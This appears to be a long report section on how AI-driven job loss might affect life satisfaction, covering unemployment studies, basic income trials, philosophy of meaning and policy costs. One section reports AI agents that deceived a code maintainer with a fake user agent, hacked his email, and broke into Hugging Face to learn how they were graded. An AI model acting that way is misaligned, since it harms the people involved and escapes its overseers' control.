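On average, people feel much better once they have a new job. Among the West German men, finding a new job raised satisfaction almost as much as losing their old one had lowered it.

Researchers disagree about whether life satisfaction fully recovers after people lose a job. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* found that on average it doesn't, whereas Clark and colleagues found that a past layoff had no lasting effect once they accounted for people's current work and income. Both can be right if the later jobs pay less or don't last. The lasting harm would then come from what happens after the layoff, which a government can influence more easily than the layoff itself.

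Even a full recovery can come too late to meet the five-year standard. Suppose a claims handler is unemployed for two years, rates her life 1.2 points lower during that time, and then returns to her old rating. Her five-year average is about half a point below that rating. To make up for this, she would have to spend the other three years 0.8 points above it. If that gain had to come from income alone, and Deaton's slope applied to her, she would need about 2.6 times her old income.

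### What a job supplies besides pay

The most influential explanation of the harm that money doesn't account for comes from Marie Jahoda, an Austrian social psychologist. In the early 1980s she argued that people take jobs for the pay but also receive five other things that they rarely notice until the job is gone:

- a structure for the day and the week
- regular contact with people outside the family
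- a share in a purpose larger than one's own
- status and identity
- a reason to be active

A claims handler has to be at her desk at nine. She talks to colleagues and customers, helps people whose houses have burned down, and has an answer when a stranger asks what she does. A pension could replace her salary but not the rest. According to Jahoda, even a dull job provides most of the five non-financial benefits of work, because they don't depend on the worker enjoying the job.

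In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had more free time but did less. The library stopped charging for loans, yet people borrowed about half as many books as before. Men walked slowly, often stopped in the street, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Many women were still busy with housework, but some also missed the factory. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley et al., 2022) quotes one who longed to return and said it was "not only for the money".

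Marienthal is a vivid case but weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers had no similar village with a working factory to compare it with. The families were also very poor, so hunger and worry about money could explain much of the apathy. Similarly, IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* traces much of the unhappiness of unemployed people today to a feeling of having less than they need, which also makes it harder to make good decisions. To find out whether work matters apart from pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one.

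### Paid work compared with the same money

Hussam and colleagues did this in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Their 745 participants were Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Bangladesh doesn't allow them to take formal jobs, and none had worked in the previous two weeks. The researchers divided them at random, by neighborhood, into three groups for eight weeks:

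| Group | Task | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recording what neighbors were doing, about three days a week, plus a short survey | $5.30 |
| Cash | Short weekly survey | $5.30 |
| Control | Short weekly survey | $0.60 |

The work took about two and a half hours a day. Participants marked a picture sheet four times a day to show what fifteen neighbors were doing, and the researchers told them that aid organizations would use the information to improve services.

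The study combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction, into one index of well-being. The work group scored 0.21 units higher than the control group. The cash group scored only 0.06 units higher than the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, a larger reduction than a year of weekly counseling achieved in a separate trial in the camps. After the eight weeks, 66% of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to work another week without pay.

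The exception was life satisfaction, which rose significantly in both groups. The money at least doubled what participants could consume in a week, so it is not surprising that they valued it. The best experiment on this subject therefore shows the benefits of work most clearly on measures other than life satisfaction, which this report uses to define a soft Singularity. A society could keep life satisfaction up with payments and still have more depression than it would with jobs.

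The experiment also tested parts of Jahoda's theory, with mixed results. Some workers received a calendar of their working days in advance, to give their weeks more structure, but did no better than the others. Workers had slightly more conversations than people in the cash group, but mainly on days off. People who had spent most of their day idle before the experiment began didn't gain more from working than others did. The clearest change was in status within the family. Men with work ranked themselves as more valuable to their families than before, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower. Women gained status from both work and cash. Everyone in the work group had some structure, contact and activity, so these may have mattered too.

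The experiment offered eight weeks of light work in a refugee camp, which is very different from a career in insurance. The participants had been idle for a long time and had few other ways to support their families. The experiment also shows the effects of gaining a job, which may differ from those of losing one. Its main finding is that work can help people in ways that the same amount of money doesn't, even when they are very poor and work less than eight hours a week.

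### Whether unhappy people lose their jobs more often

Some of the gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs exists before anyone loses a job. In Winkelmann and Winkelmann's data, employed men rated their lives at 7.6 on average in 1984, and unemployed men at 5.6. Employed men who were unemployed in a later year already rated their lives at 7.3. About a sixth of the gap could therefore reflect existing differences between people who lose their jobs and people who keep them.

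Comparing people with their own earlier ratings removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as a gloomy temperament, but it doesn't rule out that some men lost their jobs because they had become depressed. That is less likely for men who lost their jobs through bankruptcy, restructuring or trouble with a supervisor, and their satisfaction fell by 1.4 points, at least as much as the average.

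Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled natural experiments, in which people lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their mental health, and studies that followed people over time. They concluded that unemployment causes distress, and that distressed people are also slightly more likely to lose jobs and slightly less likely to find them. Gedikli et al. found preliminary evidence that the effect runs in both directions, which could trap people in a cycle of unemployment and low well-being. A fast transition would be especially hard on people in this cycle, since employers with hundreds of applicants can easily pass over anyone who seems discouraged.

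### Whether bad jobs are worth keeping

A warehouse worker with a sore back and an abusive manager might be glad to lose the job if the pay continued. Bad jobs harm people. Fear of losing a job, for example, seems to raise the risk of later depression about as much as unemployment does.

The German data give a little evidence that unemployment is often worse than a bad job. Men who left their jobs voluntarily and became unemployed lost 0.89 points of satisfaction on average. But there were only 113 of them, and some may have expected to find a better job quickly. The figure also excludes people who went straight from a bad job to another job.

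Hussam and colleagues deliberately offered a job that was neither very good nor very bad. It involved no heavy labor, the employer was easy-going, and nobody risked being fired. They warn that other kinds of work may not have the same effect. The German estimates average over good and bad jobs, and the people who lost their jobs also lost pay. Neither study can show how a warehouse worker would feel about giving up an exhausting job while keeping a full income. The average job seems to be worth more to people than its wage, but these studies don't show that every job is worth preserving.

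### Isolated losses and a general end of work

Most of these people lost their jobs in countries where most adults kept theirs. Losing a job might hurt less as more neighbors lose theirs, if part of the pain comes from being out of work when others aren't. The 2005 review found that the unemployment rate did not change the effect of unemployment on mental health, but the rates it covers are far below what a general end of work would bring. In Marienthal, nearly everyone was out of work and many were still miserable, although they lived in a country where men were expected to have jobs.

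The earnings studies apply even less well to a general end of work, because the 25% loss in Pennsylvania is the gap between an old wage and a new one. If AI left no new jobs, people would lose their whole wage and would depend on savings, family and public payments.

Retirement is the best sign in these data that the harm from not working isn't inevitable. West German men aged 30 to 49 who were neither working nor unemployed were clearly less satisfied than when they had jobs. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found no significant drop in satisfaction among men aged 50 or over, many of whom had probably retired early.

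## Whether people can live well in a society without work

Most unemployed people today have lost their wage, live in a society that expects adults to work, and may have little worthwhile to do. A society without work could replace the wage with public payments, and the expectation would probably fade once hardly anyone had a job. But if unemployed people suffer mainly because they have nothing worthwhile to do, a society without work could make nearly everyone less happy, especially if machines also did most other useful things better than people. Such a society could therefore be part of a soft Singularity only if people can find enough to do without jobs, or need less to do than many fear.

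Lost income seems to explain from less than a tenth to about half of the drop in life satisfaction when people lose a job. To find out what explains the rest, researchers have studied places where many people are out of work and people who have stopped working for reasons society approves of.

### Unemployment where it is common

If unemployed people suffer because they break a social norm, they should suffer less when more people around them are out of work. *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, by the economist Andrew Clark (2001), tested this with seven rounds of a British survey that followed the same people over time. Unemployed people had better mental well-being in regions with higher unemployment, and when their partner or other people in their household were out of work. The effect was far stronger for men.

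Clark also found that people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were somewhat more likely to look for work and less likely to stay unemployed. Where unemployment hurts less, people may therefore search less, which could keep unemployment high. Searching less is a problem when there are vacancies, but it would do no harm if there were no jobs to find.

People probably compare themselves with their neighbors more than with their whole region. *The externality cost of neighbour's at work* (Howley and Knight, 2016) matched a later British survey with employment figures for 32,482 English neighborhoods of about 1,500 residents each. On a scale of mental well-being from 0 to 36, unemployed people scored 1.9 points lower than otherwise similar people with full-time jobs. By comparison, separated people scored only 0.25 points lower than single people. The gap between unemployed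 and employed people was smaller in neighborhoods where more people were involuntarily out of work, and also among unemployed people who thought of themselves as similar to their neighbors.

But Howley and Knight cite a German study by Adrian Chadi in which unemployed people were less satisfied in regions with high unemployment, once he allowed for differences between East and West Germany. Daniel Oesch and Oliver Lipps found that in Germany and Switzerland unemployment hurt at least as much where it was common. They point out that high unemployment also makes it harder to find a job, so worse prospects may outweigh any relief from a weaker social norm to work.

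To separate the norm from job prospects, Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the norm directly. They took strong regional support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum as a sign of a strict work ethic. Unemployed people lost less well-being in regions where the work ethic was weaker. Together with the British results, this makes it likely that the norm causes some of the harm. Poor job prospects would also matter much less in a society where everyone had an income and nobody expected to find a job.

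Extending these results to a society without work is still risky. The gap narrows partly because people with jobs are often less happy when people around them are unemployed. The data also cover far too small a range of unemployment rates. Suppose unemployed people rate their lives at 6.3 in a town with 5% unemployment and 6.7 in a town with 25%. If the relationship were a straight line, they would rate their lives at 8.2 in a town where everyone was unemployed, which is higher than most workers rate theirs today. The true relationship must level off at some unknown point.

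### Retiring from unemployment

Retirement removes the expectation to work without changing much else for someone who already has no job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used this to isolate the effect of the norm. They started from a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, which in simplified form is

well-being = value of goods and free time + identity.

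Identity here means the satisfaction of living up to what is expected of one's group. A 50-year-old is expected to work and falls short without a job, but nobody expects pensioners to work. The theory therefore predicts that unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire, while on average people with jobs don't.

The German survey data from 1984 to 2009 fit this prediction. Among 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 out of 10 when they retired. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, it stayed at about 7.2. The unemployed group's income also rose by 6.2%, but based on Deaton's slope, that would explain only about 0.05 points of their increase in life satisfaction.

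Men retiring from long-term unemployment gained about 0.4 points more in satisfaction than similar men retiring from a job, whereas women who had not been unemployed for long before gained almost nothing. According to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, women who had been unemployed several times and were still looking for work gained as much as 0.9 points. On average, the new retirees returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported before they last lost a job, so Hetschko and his colleagues conclude that lost identity is the main long-term psychological harm of unemployment.

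The best objection to this conclusion is that retirement also ends job applications, rejections and worry about future work. Men who had been looking for a job gained nearly 0.7 points, about twice as much as unemployed men in general, so relief from searching may explain part of the gain. This weakens the theory of identity more than the case for a good life without work, because a society that gave everyone a secure income and expected nobody to look for a job would also remove those burdens.

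A bigger problem is that these retirees were a select group. Hetschko and colleagues included only people who said they didn't intend to work again, and people who still want a job may not gain from retiring. Germans who retired early because of unemployment also needed at least 15 years of pension insurance, so they had generally worked for many years. We can learn little from them about how a 25-year-old who will never have a job would fare.

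Unemployed people's days also seem to be better than their low life satisfaction suggests. Andreas Knabe and three other economists found that long-term unemployed Germans felt about as good over a whole day as people with jobs. They were sadder than workers during the same activities, but they spent more of the day on activities that people enjoy. This suggests that they were dissatisfied with their lives but didn't find their days empty. Many villagers in Marienthal did seem to have empty days, but they were also far poorer than these Germans.

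Among people who retired from a job, nearly as many became more satisfied as less satisfied. What they lose probably depends on the job. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt more meaning and purpose after they retired. She thinks that highly educated office workers depend on their jobs for meaning more than almost anyone else, and their work is also among the easiest for AI to do.

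### Money for people with and without jobs

Three recent experiments gave people a monthly income with no obligation to work:

| | United States | Finland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 2,000 | 122 |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €560 | €1,200 |
| Length | 3 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Who took part | People aged 21–40 with low household incomes | Unemployed people aged 25–58 | Workers aged 21–40 |
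| Effect on work | 1–2 hours less a week | Small | None that was significant |
| Effect on well-being | Gains in the first year only | Better mental well-being | Gains that mostly outlasted the payments |

The American trial, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch, is the most detailed. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares the recipients with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. The payments raised household income by about 40%. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week, and the share of recipients in the labor force fell by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the trial ruled out even small increases in the time they spent on child care, exercise or self-improvement. Younger people may be an exception, since CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults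 Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that recipients in their twenties replaced more than half of the lost working time with education.

The recipients' well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress, and no improvement in mental health after the first year. Recipients may have got used to the money or started to worry about it ending. Either way, the result suggests that cash alone may not keep people happy. But many recipients also had wages, so the trial mostly compares working people with more money to working people with less.

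Finland's experiment in 2017 and 2018 is closer to the question, because all the participants were unemployed when it began. *Removing welfare traps* explains that the payment replaced their minimum unemployment benefit, so people who stayed out of work had no more money than before. But they no longer had to look for a job, and they could keep the payment if they found one. According to the World Economic Forum's *Finland's basic-income trial found people were happier* (2020), about 18% of recipients found work in the first year, much the same as in the comparison group. In the second year 27% were working, slightly more than in the other group.

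*Basic income experiment* (2020), by Kela, the agency that paid the money, reports that recipients felt more economically secure and had better mental well-being. For those who stayed unemployed, the improvement can't have come from a higher income. A reliable payment and freedom from the employment office's demands are more likely causes, which is consistent with the gains in well-being among unemployed Germans who retired. But recipients who found work did have more money, and they may account for some of the improvement.

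The German pilot had the most encouraging results. Frankfurt School (2025) reports that participants were working people who took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, so an extra €1,200 a month was a very large raise. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment and a small shift to part-time work that could have been due to chance. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report that recipients slept better, saved more, saw more of their friends and felt more in control of their lives. According to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), about 80% of the gains in well-being and freedom to make decisions remained more than a year after the payments ended.

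It isn't clear why the gains lasted in Germany but not in the United States. One possible reason is that the Americans spent nearly all of the money, while the Germans saved some of theirs. The German estimates are also less certain because there were only 122 recipients. Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, says that simply being able to leave a job changes how people experience it. That benefit would disappear in a society without jobs.

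### Why such trials can't test a whole society

A claims handler who receives $1,000 a month for three years gets $36,000. She would be unwise to give up a $60,000 job that she will need again in the fourth year. If the payments lasted thirty years, she would get $360,000 and might well decide to work less. Short trials therefore probably underestimate how much people would cut back if the payments were permanent. They may also underestimate how much permanent payments would ease people's worries about money, since people in a short trial know the payments will soon end.

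The people around the recipients also keep working. If the claims handler stops working, her friends are still at the office on Tuesday afternoon, and strangers still ask what she does. In a society without work, her friends would be free too. Stevenson notes that people benefit from having time off together, as they do at weekends, as well as from the amount of time off they have. A trial can't reproduce this unless it pays nearly everyone in a town.

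A pilot that pays a few thousand people doesn't change prices or taxes. If every tenant in a city received an extra $1,000 a month, landlords could take some of it by raising rents. About 140,000 private donors funded the German pilot, more than a thousand for each recipient, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. A national program would depend on taxes, and voters or governments could reduce it at any time.

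Most importantly, recipients could still choose to work, and most of those in the German and American trials did. The trials can show what people do with more money and a choice of jobs, but not how they would feel if the jobs were gone.

### Housewives and labor-saving machines

American housewives in the mid-20th century already had some of what a society without work would offer. Many lived on a husband's income, and society expected them to stay at home. Machines then took over much of their unpaid work. If income and social approval were enough for a good life, they should have been content.

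In Stevenson's account, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food at first led families to expect cleaner houses, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals instead of creating more free time. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together did half a century later. But the work was less necessary than before, and many women felt that it lacked a purpose. In 1963 the writer Betty Friedan called their discontent "the problem that has no name" and urged women to find new purposes in education, civic life, creative work and paid jobs. By the end of the century 60% of women were in the labor force, up from less than a third.

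This seems to show that people need useful work even when they have money and approval, but the later evidence on happiness doesn't fit that explanation well. American women's reported happiness fell in the 1970s and 1980s, as more of them took jobs. Stevenson attributes this to rapid changes in their social roles. Marinescu points out that both working and stay-at-home mothers became less satisfied, so neither having a job nor lacking one explains the decline. She suspects the cause was a new norm that required women to have both a successful career and a successful family.

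Housewives also lacked independence, as well as useful work. For generations, law and custom had limited women's right to own a business, open a bank account or make decisions within a marriage. A housewife who had to ask her husband for money was in a very different position from a citizen with her own public income. Her discontent is therefore only weak evidence that free people with money and time would be unhappy without work.

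The United States has also made it respectable for teenagers and older people not to work. Stevenson notes that as productivity rose in the 20th century, much of the reduction in work came in childhood and old age. Teenagers who were no longer needed on farms went to high school, which gave them a new way to gain status, and older people became pensioners. But these changes took decades, and students were still preparing for work, while most pensioners had already done theirs.

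### A few hours of work a week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes also used housewives as an example when he considered how people would cope with leisure. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. People would then have to learn to use their freedom after countless generations of struggling for a living. He feared something like a general nervous breakdown, of the kind he thought was already common among wealthy wives who no longer had to cook and clean. To ease the change, he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

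Incomes have risen about as much as Keynes expected, but full-time workers still work far more than fifteen hours a week. The obvious objection to his forecast is that people kept wanting new things, including higher status than their neighbors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether such wants could keep people working indefinitely. They can do so only while human labor is needed to satisfy them, so AI could still bring the leisure that worried Keynes.

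His idea of sharing out the work has some support. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), the sociologist Daiga Kamerāde and her colleagues followed more than 70,000 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When people who had been unemployed or at home with children took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Longer hours brought no further improvement. The refugees in Bangladesh also benefited from working about seven and a half hours a week.

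If eight hours of work a week are enough, five people can share one 40-hour job. AI could take over 80% of paid hours, and everyone who works full time today could still have a job. A claims handler whose hours fell from 40 to eight would earn $12,000 instead of $60,000 at the same hourly rate, so she would also need a large public income. Her employer would have to train five people instead of one, and customers might have to explain their case to several of them.

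The British results may exaggerate what such jobs do for people. Someone recovering from depression is more likely to take a small job, so better health may sometimes lead to the job. The benefit might also come from being able to say one has a job, which would matter less in a society where few people did. If a machine could do the eight hours of work better for almost nothing, the workers would know that their job existed only to keep them busy.

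### Achievement and games

The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks most people would be better off without paid work. In his view, work is structurally bad because employers organize it in ways that put people in hierarchies and limit their control over their time. He argues that people can find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activities instead, and that they would do so more often if they didn't have to earn a living.

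But in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) Danaher also describes dangers that remain even if everyone has plenty of money. Marinescu summarizes two that are closely tied to the loss of work. In the severance problem, people's actions no longer make much difference to the world, so they lose the sense of achievement. In the agency problem, they have fewer chances to contribute something valuable to others or to exercise virtues. For example, a former claims handler might spend years studying a disease and then find that AI has already developed a better treatment than she ever could. She might then offer to help her neighbors with their paperwork and learn that their software has already done it.

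Danaher proposes a life built largely around games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Since players choose the obstacles for their own sake, a machine that plays better doesn't make their effort pointless. People can still develop skill, compete, make friends and invent new games. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still enjoy playing it even though computers play better.

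Critics can object that games don't solve the severance problem. A chess master and the inventor of a vaccine may show equal skill and persistence, but only the inventor has saved lives. Many people want their efforts to matter in that way, which no game can offer. Danaher's defenders could reply that if AI supplies the vaccine, nobody is worse off because a human didn't invent it. The patients aren't, but the would-be inventor has lost the chance to help them. Games do somewhat better on the agency problem, since a coach or a loyal teammate can do a lot for other people.

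Marinescu thinks people's attitude matters more than the task. Her example is Hirayama, the main character of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care and pride. But his work is useful to the people who come in after him, and the example would be less convincing if a robot had already cleaned the toilets.

She also notes that wages encourage people to work, while nothing similar would encourage them to pursue what makes their lives worth living. Companies could also use AI to capture people's attention for profit. The American cash trial partly supports her concern, because recipients as a whole spent their extra time on leisure without exercising more or doing more to improve themselves. But they gained only one or two hours a week, which is too little time to build a new life.

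### When no effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines technology so advanced that people no longer need to make an effort even outside work. Someone without a job today may exercise to stay healthy or practice to learn the piano. If a pill could keep her just as healthy and a machine could put the skill into her brain, she would lose the usual reasons for doing either.

Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, such as climbing a mountain on foot. And they could give one another purposes. If a woman wants her brother to play at her wedding, a robot can't take his place, even if it plays better. Traditions that require a person to take part could also provide purposes.

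If someone adopts a purpose only to have one, it may seem hollow, since she could drop it whenever it became difficult. This is the most serious objection to Bostrom's proposal, though it applies less to purposes that involve other people. The brother can't abandon the wedding without letting his sister down. But most people probably couldn't fill every day with such occasions, and a brother who knows his sister invented the task to keep him busy may not value it much.

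The same technology would also make life satisfaction a poor measure of whether people live well. If a drug could make anyone rate their life at 10, a society could pass the five-year standard by handing it out, even if people did nothing they cared about. Many philosophers would deny that such people were living well. This problem is much further off than job loss, because AI that can settle insurance claims is still far from able to redesign a brain.

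### People who have built their lives around work

Even if a society without work could be good, people who lose their jobs on the way there may not be able to enjoy it. Scripter (2026) focuses on these people in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, published in *AI & Society*. He responds to philosophers who say that losing work doesn't threaten meaning because people can find meaning elsewhere, in family, sports, religion or politics.

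The economist Daniel Susskind argues that the connection between work and meaning is not fixed. He thinks people find meaning in their jobs mainly because they spend so much of their lives there, and that in a world without work they would find it in whatever they did instead. Scripter grants this point but replies that today's workers did not grow up in that world. They live in a society where a job brings respect and the chance to contribute, and where people who lose one may come to see themselves as losers in general.

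Scripter's second argument is that people find meaning in commitments and projects that they build up over many years and that become part of who they are. A claims handler may have spent two decades learning how to deal with families whose homes have burned down. Gardening may be just as worthwhile, but she hasn't built her life around it and can't just decide to care about it as much. He compares losing such work to grief. He accepts that many people will find new projects, but expects this to be slow and difficult, and thinks that some never will.

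The evidence on adaptation is the strongest reason to doubt that such losses are usually permanent. People build their lives around marriages too, yet Germans mostly recovered from divorce or the death of a spouse. Long-term unemployed people became more satisfied as soon as they retired, without starting a new career. Scripter could answer that a satisfied person may still have lost something important, and that people who retire at 60 have usually had time to complete their main projects. His argument makes it plausible that some people will never recover, but it doesn't show how many.

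He also agrees that people who have never known work may have nothing to miss. That makes a slow transition look better, since older workers could keep their jobs while younger people planned different lives. But the norm that people should work would persist after the first young people gave up on finding a job. If 20% of adults were permanently out of work while the rest had jobs, they would face much the same disapproval that unemployed people face now. The early and middle years of a transition could therefore be worse for people without work than the end.

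Giving these people an accepted role might help, as retirement helped unemployed Germans. For example, a country could gradually lower its pension age as AI took over more work. VoxEU cautions against simply forcing unemployed people to retire, because a government that makes them stop looking for work still can't make them accept that they are retired.

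## What would decide which path occurs

Whether the Singularity is soft or hard depends on whether AI systems do what people intend, how quickly employers replace workers, and whether those workers get an income or other work in time. AI companies decide how carefully they build their systems, employers decide whom to replace, and legislatures decide who gets public money. In late 2026 AI companies were moving much faster than legislatures.

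### Whether AI does what people intend

If AI systems more capable than people pursued goals nobody had chosen, the harm would go far beyond lost jobs. A public income wouldn't help people if their government had lost control of the country. A soft Singularity would almost certainly require any superhuman AI to behave well, though good behavior alone wouldn't guarantee one.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). At 10% a year, the risk over three years would be about 27%. He expects the risk to be higher if developers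 race ahead without precautions.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff.

Christiano's main worry is that training rewards AI for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people. An AI that can raise its score by deceiving the grader may learn to do so. In an example he gave from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

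*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But if all three relied on people noticing when an AI lies, an AI that lied well enough could defeat them all. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve, but people would have to trust those systems before the problem is solved.

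Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, interpret the same kind of evidence differently. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The agents did little damage, hid their traces badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behavior becomes visible while AI systems are still far from able to cause serious harm, which would give people time to respond. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do and recommend defenses against specific risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

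They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

The incidents of 2026 show that people can catch clumsy systems early. They are weaker evidence about systems that hide their traces well, because successful deception leaves no incident to study. The risk of a takeover would also matter even if it were lower than Christiano thinks. If it were 1% a year, and a takeover would kill half of all people, each person would face a 0.5% risk of dying from it every year. That is about three times the extra yearly risk of death that displaced men in Pennsylvania faced in the years after their layoffs.

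### Who sets the pace

In *How change agencies can affect our path towards a singularity* (2017), Zheng and Akhmad argue that the path to a Singularity, or away from one, depends on how "change agencies" interact, meaning the groups that steer a new technology, from researchers and entrepreneurs to governments. Anyone who wants to control the outcome therefore has to understand what each group wants, and in 2026 these groups wanted different things.

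Developers want to stay ahead of their rivals, which makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he expects to take at least months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, an adversary could steal the methods and take the lead as soon as the companies slowed down for safety. He says few people share his view, but he considers a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Such a pause would do less for workers than for safety, because employers could go on replacing people with the AI they already had.

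Employers want lower costs, and they also have competitors. An insurer that keeps its claims handlers while other insurers replace theirs may have to charge more and lose customers. So far, few employers seem to have made large cuts because of AI. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that American employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts between January and October 2026, including only 1,265 in October. The total was about a fifth of all announced cuts but fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Some of these employers may have used AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

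Governments can slow all employers at once, for example by taxing or limiting automation, so that no company loses customers by waiting. But Tawil points out that American policy speeds up AI development and adoption, partly because some officials think this is necessary to beat China. A government that fears losing a race to another country has much the same problem as an insurer that fears losing customers.

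Voters have begun to resist data centers. In the November 2026 midterm elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them went against development, according to J.P. Morgan figures that Cameron cites. Voters worried about electricity bills and water as well as jobs. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the bank, expects longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays, though she notes that earlier attempts to slow construction were temporary or made little progress.

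Fewer data centers would make computing scarcer, which could spread job losses over more years, as it does in Restrepo's model. But the delay might be short. If the price of using AI for a task halves every six months, a shortage that doubled the price would delay job losses by only six months. Companies can also build data centers in another county or country.

Cameron also cites an analysis by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek that contrasts a "runaway scenario" of widespread job displacement with one in which regulation and public distrust keep the effects on jobs manageable. The midterms made the second, slower scenario somewhat more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, but most new federal laws would still need President Trump's signature.

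### Whether income arrives before jobs go

Even if nobody slows AI, people who lose their jobs could avoid most of the financial harm if they received another income in time. The main proposals for providing that income differ in how soon they pay, how much they cost and who they leave out.

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wage while she looks for a job, for up to 26 weeks in most American states. Wage insurance applies when people find a new job that pays less than their old one, and it pays them part of the difference. A basic income goes to everyone, with or without a job. With a public fund, the government owns shares in companies on behalf of its citizens and pays them some of the returns.

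Suppose a claims handler loses her $60,000 job and, after six months of looking, finds one that pays $45,000. The table assumes unemployment insurance replaces half her old wage and wage insurance covers half her pay cut for two years.

| | When money arrives | Cost | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Within weeks | $15,000 for her | New graduates, most self-employed people, and people whose benefits have run out |
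| Wage insurance | After she starts a new job | $15,000 for her | People who find no job |
| Basic income of $12,000 a year | Within weeks, once a law and taxes are in place | $3.2 trillion a year for all American adults | Nobody, but it replaces only a fifth of her old wage |
| Public fund | After years of growth | Depends on how the government gets the shares | People who lose their jobs before the fund is large |

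The two kinds of insurance are cheap because they pay only people who have suffered a loss. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace a share of American workers over ten years, with 9% at the top of their range. At 9%, about 15 million people would lose their jobs. Either kind of insurance would then cost about $23 billion a year at the rates in the table, and the basic income would cost about 140 times as much.

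But both assume that people find other work fairly soon. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies as well. Two years of wage insurance would also be too short, since the earnings losses in Pennsylvania lasted far longer. Tawil recommends designing and testing wage insurance now, because it would be useful across a wide range of forecasts. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed scheme for protecting workers from disruption by AI.

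A public fund has the opposite weakness, since it would pay little at first but grow along with AI. If the government acquired a tenth of a group of AI companies worth $10 trillion, the fund would hold $1 trillion. A 4% annual payout would give each adult about $150 a year. If the companies became ten times as valuable, each adult would get about $1,500, still only an eighth of the basic income in the table.

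The usual model for a public investment fund is Alaska's, which invests some of the state's oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. A fund gives people a claim on profits that doesn't depend on having a job, but politicians can still reduce it. Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, after oil revenue fell.

Proposals for universal basic capital would give people shares of their own, which politicians would find harder to take back. But a family that had just lost its wages might have to sell its shares at once and miss the later gains that the policy was meant to spread.

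### What a basic income would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults and a national income of roughly $27 trillion a year. The cost of a basic income as a share of national income is

number of adults × yearly payment / national income.

| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of national income today | If AI doubles national income | If AI raises it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
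| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 12% | 6% | 1.2% |
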